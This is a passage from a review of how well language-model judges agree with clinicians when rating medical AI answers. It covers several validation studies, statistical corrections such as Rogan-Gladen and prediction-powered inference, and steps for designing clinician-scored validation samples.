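Ding and colleagues also trained a judge on 10,000 other questions. Agreement rose from 52.2% to 57.5% with one training method and to 54.9% with another. Both scores remained well below that of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training data came from a larger Qwen model and, unlike DermEval's, contained no doctors' verdicts.

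The models tested as judges in Med-RewardBench are all old now, and current models may do much better. But the benchmark has no version without the images, so even a high score would not show that a judge had used them.

### Favourable results from text

The most favourable results come from tasks where the judge can check a text against other text in its prompt. In *Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges* (2025), Croxford and colleagues had judges score summaries of English patient records using a standard rating form. Pakull and colleagues report that the intraclass correlation with human raters was 0.82 and the median difference in scores was zero. They also cite a project that checked individual statements for factual support, in which the judge agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the two clinicians who agreed most with each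 other.

The German audit by Pakull and colleagues is a reason for caution about such figures. On report summaries, its judges reached 0.62–0.87 on AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores, so many looked about as good as Croxford's. But on the same summaries, every judge's average error was larger than the disagreement among the clinicians.

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because its sample came from real patients and contained many errors. An assistant at the Mayo Clinic answered 1,285 messages from 112 people about their operations. Two physicians independently reviewed each exchange and settled any disagreement, with help from a third if necessary. They first decided whether the assistant should answer the question, and then whether it had responded correctly.

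The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked through the same decisions in order. It received the details of the operation and the clinic's approved guidance, but no images. Physicians had refined its prompt using 132 invented questions and did not change it afterwards.

The same model therefore judged text in both this study and the radiology study, and the raw agreement was almost the same. The other measures were very different:

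| | Radiology answers | Questions about operations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Agreement if the judge always gave the most common verdict | 97.2% | 68.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Flawed answers flagged | 22 of 34 (65%) | 322 of 357 (90%) |
| Good answers flagged | 99 of 1,166 (8%) | 50 of 928 (5%) |

The rarity of errors explains much of the gap in kappa, but not why the judge caught a larger share of the flawed answers in the second study. The refined prompt and the approved guidance may have helped. The errors may also have been easier to spot. Collaco and colleagues counted a response as wrong if the assistant had failed to find the information it needed, and an unanswered question is much easier to notice than a wrong dose.

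The assistant and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge was grading its own model's answers. It put the assistant's accuracy at 71.1%, slightly below the 72.2% the physicians gave it, so there is no sign of general favouritism. But the study tested only one judge and one assistant, so it can't show whether a different model would have caught the 35 wrong answers that the judge accepted.

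### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) also used only text, but its result was much less favourable. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote 524 questions about patients. Five models and a local clinician answered each one, giving about 3,000 answers.

Six Rwandan general practitioners worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, and the third led a discussion of any scores more than a point apart. Five model judges scored the same answers using a prompt that contained the full rubric, four examples of human scoring and an instruction to ignore length.

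A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs:

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Close to the clinicians |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Somewhat lenient |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Much harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Much more lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Somewhat lenient |

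Combining the judges helped only a little. The best panel, with weights fitted to the clinicians' scores, was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, while a panel with equal weights was equivalent on only one.

All the judges failed at rating answers for demographic bias, meaning bias related to age, gender, ethnicity or wealth. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, whereas the clinicians saw problems in some. The judges did not fail in the same way when rating understanding of the local context, so unfamiliarity with Rwanda can't be the whole explanation.

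The study also measured length bias by comparing the judges' preference for long answers with the clinicians'. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the clinicians' odds of giving it a higher score rose by 20%. GPT-5's odds rose by the same amount, but Claude's rose by 157% and Gemini's by 238%, despite the instruction to ignore length. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant material, but not about omissions, so a judge may be more lenient about padding in an explanation than about a missing finding.

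The clinicians favoured answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family. This may reflect bias, but Williams and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they could not rule out that the clinicians' answers were better. They acknowledge that when a judge disagrees with clinicians, the judge may be right.

Most judges agreed with clinicians less in Kinyarwanda than in English. MedGemma's average gap from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points and GPT-5's by 0.12, while GPT-OSS's shrank by 0.13. The most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician, so developers will want to use judges despite these results.

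The largest comparison, *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (2026), collected ratings from more than 400 physicians at several centres. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium* that these ratings also differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. With so many physicians, a few unusual raters are unlikely to explain the difference.

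### Which criteria agree best

The review by Genovese and colleagues found that judges agree best with clinicians on concrete qualities, such as grammar, internal consistency and fit with medical consensus. Agreement is lower on empathy and on how harmful an error would be. In one of the studies they describe, GPT-4's scores for the emotional bond in counselling sessions correlated at only 0.47 with human scores, even with detailed guidelines.

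In some studies, factual accuracy is among the hardest qualities to judge. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a text-only study of public health questions, had two people and a model judge review 100 answers. Overall, the judge agreed with the second reviewer (kappa 0.55) about as well as the first reviewer did (0.56). Factual consistency was the hardest quality for both the people and the judge to assess reliably.

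The German audit found something similar in summaries of nursing records. Agreement between judges and clinicians (AC2) was above 0.9 on whether a summary was comprehensible, organised and succinct, but 0.45–0.68 on whether it was accurate and 0.51–0.71 on whether it cited its sources properly. Readers can judge organisation from the summary alone, but to judge accuracy they have to compare it with a long record. The high figures may overstate agreement, though, because AC2, like AC1, can be high when nearly every text gets the same score.

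Bokov and colleagues measured agreement on criteria much closer to those for medical explanations, though their judge was also text-only. Models wrote second opinions on difficult published cases, and six physicians scored them from 0 to 3. A search program then rewrote the judge's instructions for each criterion separately, using 80 cases, to bring its scores closer to the physicians'. These are the average errors on cases from a separate group of 30, before and after the rewriting:

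| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Factual grounding | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| Use of the available data | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Priority given to each problem | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Coherence of reasoning | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Final conclusion | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Better instructions halved the error for factual grounding but did not reduce it for coherence of reasoning, the criterion closest to logical correctness. An error of 0.89 is nearly a third of the scale. The physician-rated sample was small, so the minor changes mean little.

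The judge's scores for the final conclusion differed from physicians' scores by an average of 1.67 points. This is a poor result, because a judge that gave every conclusion 1.5 without reading it could never be more than 1.5 points off. The measure may include penalties for unusable scores, which would explain some of the error. But the criterion also combines clarity, supporting evidence, expressed uncertainty and agreement with the correct diagnosis in one score, and it was the only criterion for which the judge saw the correct diagnosis. A judge might give a clear, cautious conclusion 0 because the diagnosis is wrong, while a physician gives it credit for everything else.

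### Why the results differ

Williams and colleagues contrast their findings with HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians across 34 criteria. They suggest that the rubrics may explain the difference. HealthBench uses specific yes-or-no items, while the Rwandan rubric uses 1-to-5 scores for qualities as broad as logical reasoning. Checking whether an explanation "states that the windpipe is not shifted" requires much less judgment than scoring its reasoning.

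HealthBench compared the judge's verdicts with clinicians' on individual items, while Williams and colleagues' Rwandan study compared the judge's average score with the clinicians' average. A judge that always scored half a point too low would fail the Rwandan test even if it ranked every answer correctly.

The judges in the Rwandan study also did poorly on individual answers. They agreed more with one another (average weighted kappa 0.53) than with the clinicians they were meant to replace (0.22). Agreement between clinicians was low too (0.32), even though discussion had brought their paired scores within a point of each other. One likely reason is that most of the scores were close together to begin with, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little.

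The raters' background may matter too. The Rwandan doctors knew what a local health worker could realistically do, while the Mayo Clinic physicians checked answers against guidance their clinic had approved. The judge at the Mayo Clinic also had that guidance, but the Rwandan judges had no local guidelines in their prompt. Williams and colleagues think adding such guidelines might narrow the gap.

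GPT-5's strictness is the most consistent finding across these studies. It was harsher than the clinicians on eight of the eleven criteria in the Rwanda study, and was the strictest judge in MedRealMM, in the tests for MAM-AI and in the study by Byun and colleagues. The Gemini models showed no consistent pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was very lenient in the Rwanda study, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was stricter than the radiologists, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was stricter than the physicians in MedRealMM. A developer can expect GPT-5 to give low scores, but has to measure how low on each new task.

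Other differences between results have no good explanation yet. Chen and colleagues found that, on everyday images, judges did best when choosing between two responses. In medicine, this method gave some of the weakest results, both in Med-RewardBench, where judges saw images, and in the German audit, where they did not. Chance-corrected agreement on the German discharge summaries was only 0.20–0.50.

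It is also unclear when extra reasoning helps. Pakull and colleagues tested two versions of the same Qwen model on letters to cancer patients. With identical instructions, the ordinary version detected 90% of the serious errors, while the version that reasons at length detected 62%. The reasoning version also raised fewer false alarms, so it may have had a higher threshold for flagging errors.

### Small and missing validation studies

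Many projects have much less evidence than these that their judge can be trusted. The 49 studies in the smaller review by Li and colleagues typically relied on about three experts, or none, and only four were about generating or evaluating reports. The 134 studies in the other review used such varied statistics that many results can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues list accuracy, precision, recall and several other measures for judges that give labels, and various kinds of average error for those that give scores.

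*MEDIC* (2024) is a text-only evaluation of clinical models. One clinician scored answers to 73 questions for safety, risk mitigation and practicality, and three judges scored the same answers from 1 to 5. *MEDIC* took the small average differences as confirmation that its approach was reliable, but a favourable comparison with a single clinician can mean little.

The average difference between a judge's scores and a clinician's can be zero even if every score the judge gives is wrong. Suppose a clinician gives the dangerous pneumothorax explanation 2 for safety and the shorter one 5, while the judge gives them 4 and 3. The judge's errors, two points too high and two points too low, average to zero, but it has rated the dangerous explanation as safer. For two of the judges, *MEDIC* also treats the lack of a statistically significant difference on safety as a sign of agreement, but with only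 73 questions, a real difference could easily go undetected. Williams and colleagues avoided this mistake by requiring positive evidence that the scores were close.

Some projects use a model as a judge even when its ratings don't match those of clinicians. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, which is also text-only, GPT-4o joined four medical professionals as a fifth evaluator, and its ratings differed significantly from theirs. GPT-4o was also one of the models being ranked. The project had prompted it to value conciseness and accuracy as a busy physician would, but describing these priorities in the prompt was not enough to reproduce the clinicians' ratings.

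Nor does a large sample help much if it contains few mistakes, as the radiology study shows with its 34 flawed answers among 1,200.

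## Correcting judge scores with a clinician-scored sample

Developers usually collect clinicians' scores only to show that a judge is good enough to use. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that they then discard those scores and report only the judge's. Developers could also use the clinicians' scores to correct the judge's scores on thousands of explanations that no clinician has read.

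The correction can be large. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a text-only study of clinical answers, the judge flagged 44% of 120 answers as unsafe, while the majority of the human reviewers flagged 6.7%.

### Correcting a rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

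true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the formula for a judge's reported share of hallucinations, solved for the true share. The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate, and dividing by the denominator scales up the result to account for missed hallucinations.

The judge in the 200-statement example had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98.9%. If it flags 5% of a model's statements, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.05 − 0.011) ÷ 0.389, or 10%. If it flags 8% of a second model's statements, the corrected rate is about 17.7%.

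When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. This judge's specificity was estimated from 180 sound statements, two of which it wrongly flagged. If it had flagged four, the first model's corrected rate would have been 7.4% instead of 10%.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge flagged fewer than 1.1% of statements, the corrected rate would be negative. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that a negative rate means the flagged rate is incompatible with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction on reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative rates with zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge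 flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from such a result.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Apart from small adjustments, it comes from this variance:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N* + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *m*₀] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

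Here *p* is the proportion flagged among *N* statements that only the judge has checked, and *θ* is the corrected proportion. *Se* and *Sp* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on *m*₁ hallucinated and *m*₀ sound statements.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 2,000 further statements. If the clinicians' sample contains 20 hallucinated and 180 sound statements, the corrected rate is 10% plus or minus 7.0 percentage points. Even if the judge checked a million statements, the margin would be 6.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 hallucinated statements in the clinicians' sample.

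Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a judge whose error rates they knew. The usual confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the interval around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

The calculation for the second model assumed that the judge catches 40% of its hallucinations too. If the judge catches 60% of them, the corrected rate is about 11.7% instead of 17.7%, and the two models have nearly equal rates. Sensitivity could easily differ this much, since JUPE showed that the way an answer is explained can change how often judges reject it. A developer therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each model compared.

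*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Two small models answered text-only biology exam questions, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The correction amplified a difference in how well the judge could assess each model. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 means that the verdicts carry no information.

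Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The formula can't produce a useful estimate with a judge this weak.

A shared correction can also misstate the gap between two models when the judge's error rates for them are similar. On mathematics questions, those error rates did not differ clearly, and the models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

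*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, shares information between systems in another way. It groups cases by the judge's verdict and assumes that, within each group, the reference verdicts do not depend on which system produced the case. The reference standard accepted 85.0% of the final diagnoses that the judge had accepted. But the diagnoses a judge accepts are usually more likely to be right when they come from a more accurate system. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. Then 92% of the diagnoses it accepts are right for a system that is correct 80% of the time, but only 75% for one that is correct half the time. Using the same figure for both systems would understate the difference between them.

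### A medical application

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction in a text-only medical study. Five models answered 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. Three medical students checked 100 answers from one of the models, BioMistral-7B, and their majority verdict became the standard. GPT-4o accepted 83 of the 87 right answers and 2 of the 13 wrong ones. Liao and colleagues used these rates to correct GPT-4o's scores for all five models.

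Thirteen wrong answers are far too few to estimate how often GPT-4o accepts a wrong answer. The rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 42%. The study reports a corrected accuracy of 76.9% plus or minus 1.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-8B, but a rate of 4% would give about 80%, and a rate of 42% about 65%. GPT-4o's error rates were also measured on BioMistral's answers and may not hold for the other models' answers.

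*Med-HEAL* deserves credit for correcting its scores, but problems with the sample itself make the corrected figures less certain than they look. The students agreed poorly with one another (kappa 0.287), mainly because the one who had not yet started clinical training was stricter. The sample was meant to contain 63 answers that GPT-4o had accepted and 37 that it had rejected, but the published counts are 85 and 15.

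### Correcting an average score

Scores from 1 to 5 need a different method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of model predictions with a small set of real measurements. For a judge, the corrected average is:

corrected mean = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (clinician's score − judge's score) on the small set

Suppose the judge scores 2,000 of a model's explanations for freedom from hallucination, and the mean is 3.9. Clinicians and the judge both score another 100 of the model's explanations, chosen at random, and the clinicians' scores are 0.4 lower on average. The corrected mean is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

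The method works whatever the reason for the judge's leniency, and even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the 100 explanations are representative of the 2,000. It corrects only the average. If the judge gave the dangerous pneumothorax explanation a 4, that score is still wrong, and the corrected mean can't show which explanations need attention.

The variance of the corrected mean is:

variance = (variance of the differences between judge and clinicians ÷ *n*) + (variance of the judge's scores ÷ *N*)

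*n* is the number of explanations in the small set and *N* is the number in the large one. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, the variance is 0.36 ÷ 100 + 0.81 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.004, and the 95% interval is 3.5 plus or minus 0.12. If the clinicians' own scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, their 100 scores alone would give an interval of plus or minus 0.20. Without the judge, the clinicians would have to score about 250 explanations to get an interval as narrow as the combined one.

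The correction removes a constant error, such as always scoring one point too high, so only the variation in error from one explanation to the next matters.

### When the judge saves little clinician time

If the differences between judge and clinician scores vary as much as the clinicians' scores do, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of clinician scores needed. With the standard deviations above, this happens when the correlation between judge and clinicians is 0.45, about the highest that any judge achieved in the MORQA comparison.

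A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, which shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a well-chosen weight makes the result at least as precise as the clinicians' scores alone. The gain can still be small. Kim calculates how many human scores a study needs to be as precise as one with *n*\* human scores and no judge. However many explanations the judge scores, the number cannot fall below:

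*n*\* × (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human scores and the best prediction of them from the judge's. Suppose a study without a judge would need 200 clinician scores. If *ρ*² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 explanations, 65 clinician scores are enough. If the correlation is 0.4, *ρ*² is only 0.16 and the study still needs 171.

The same choice arises with yes-or-no verdicts. These are the results for the 200 statements checked by clinicians and the 2,000 checked only by the judge:

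| Method | Estimated hallucination rate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 5% | ±1.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% | ±7.0 |
| Clinicians' 200 verdicts alone | 10% | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±3.7 |
| PPI++ | 10% | ±3.6 |

The raw rate has the smallest margin of error but is wrong by half. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one based on the clinicians' scores alone, because the formula uses those scores only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out the number of hallucinations the clinicians found. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen method in large samples.

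Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human verdicts alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and the true rate must not be too close to 0 or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on general chatbot comparisons met these conditions, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set.

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the clinicians' sample can contain extra errors. If half of the 200 statements were hallucinated, plain prediction-powered inference would put the model's hallucination rate at 34%, while the Rogan-Gladen result would still be 10%. The remedy for this bias in prediction-powered inference, which Kim's method uses, is to record each item's chance of selection and give more weight to items that were less likely to be chosen.

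The safer choice for most developers is the weighted version of PPI++, with clinician scores for every model compared. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, although its estimate of the lead, 14.9 points, was too high.

### Designing a validation study

Both corrections depend on the clinician-scored sample, so the study that produces it needs planning. The steps below are in the order a developer would take them.

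1. **Fix the rubric and prompt on separate cases.** A prompt revised until it matches clinicians on certain cases will look better on those cases than on new ones, and a correction based on them will be too small. The same applies to cases used to train the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) improved a judge with only 93 physician-scored responses from two cases, but a developer who did this would need other cases to test it. Public data can overlap too. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), which describes the tests used for MAM-AI, warns that the physician-labelled HealthBench set for checking judges uses the same 872 prompts as one of the tests that the judge then scores.

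2. **Sample across models, image types and rare serious errors.** A judge may assess one model better than another, or read chest X-rays better than skin photographs, and a pooled sample would hide this. Serious errors need extra cases because a random sample contains so few. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that if 1% of cases involve serious harm, clinicians must review about 1,000 to expect ten. The judge's flags should not decide which cases to add, since that would leave out the errors it misses. The study of unsafe clinical answers avoided this by choosing cases with information removed and prompts that pressed the model to commit to an answer. Its estimate of sensitivity still rested on only six to eight unsafe answers. In their scoping review, Li and colleagues also recommend including known errors of different severity, to check that the judge doesn't treat a life-threatening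 error like a minor one.

3. **Hide authorship and the judge's scores from the clinicians.** A clinician who knows that a well-regarded model wrote an explanation may read it more generously. One who sees the judge's score may move towards it, as radiologists did in the study by Shin and colleagues. Clinicians do need the image, or they will miss the same errors as a judge that reads only the reference.

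4. **Have at least two clinicians score each case independently.** With one clinician, every slip counts as an error by the judge. A second score reveals the slips and shows how well clinicians agree with each other, and a third clinician can settle disputes. More are better if the results have to convince anyone else, since *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* found that a different set of graders can struggle to reproduce the scores of a small physician panel.

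5. **Choose the sample size from the precision needed.** To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points, clinicians need to find about 60 hallucinated statements. At a hallucination rate of 10%, that means checking about 600 statements for each model. For average scores, a pilot study can supply the variances. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for the calculation and includes an example with close-up images of skin lesions. Kim advises planning for a lower correlation than the pilot suggests, because a small pilot can overestimate it. Statements from the same explanation also tend to be right or wrong together. All 20 hallucinations in the example came from five explanations, so the margins in the table above are too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers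 instead of single comparisons, and a medical study could resample whole cases.

6. **Report the results by criterion.** An average can hide a criterion on which the judge is useless. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. These differences also show where clinicians' time is best spent. In one of Kim's examples, the judge predicts human scores well for half of the cases (*ρ*² of 0.8) and poorly for the rest (0.3). The best plan needs 33 human scores from the first half and 61 from the second, while a plan that concentrates on the first half needs 195 in all. For each criterion and model, Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and stating which correction was used and whether the models shared error rates.

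7. **Repeat the study when the judge, the prompt or the candidate models change.** Any of these changes can alter the judge's error rates. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, the clinicians don't have to score anything again, because the developer can run the new version on the explanations they have already scored. But a developer who tries twenty prompts on the same explanations and keeps the best has turned the validation set into a tuning set, and needs fresh cases. A new candidate model always needs new clinician scores, because its explanations may contain errors that the judge has never been tested on.
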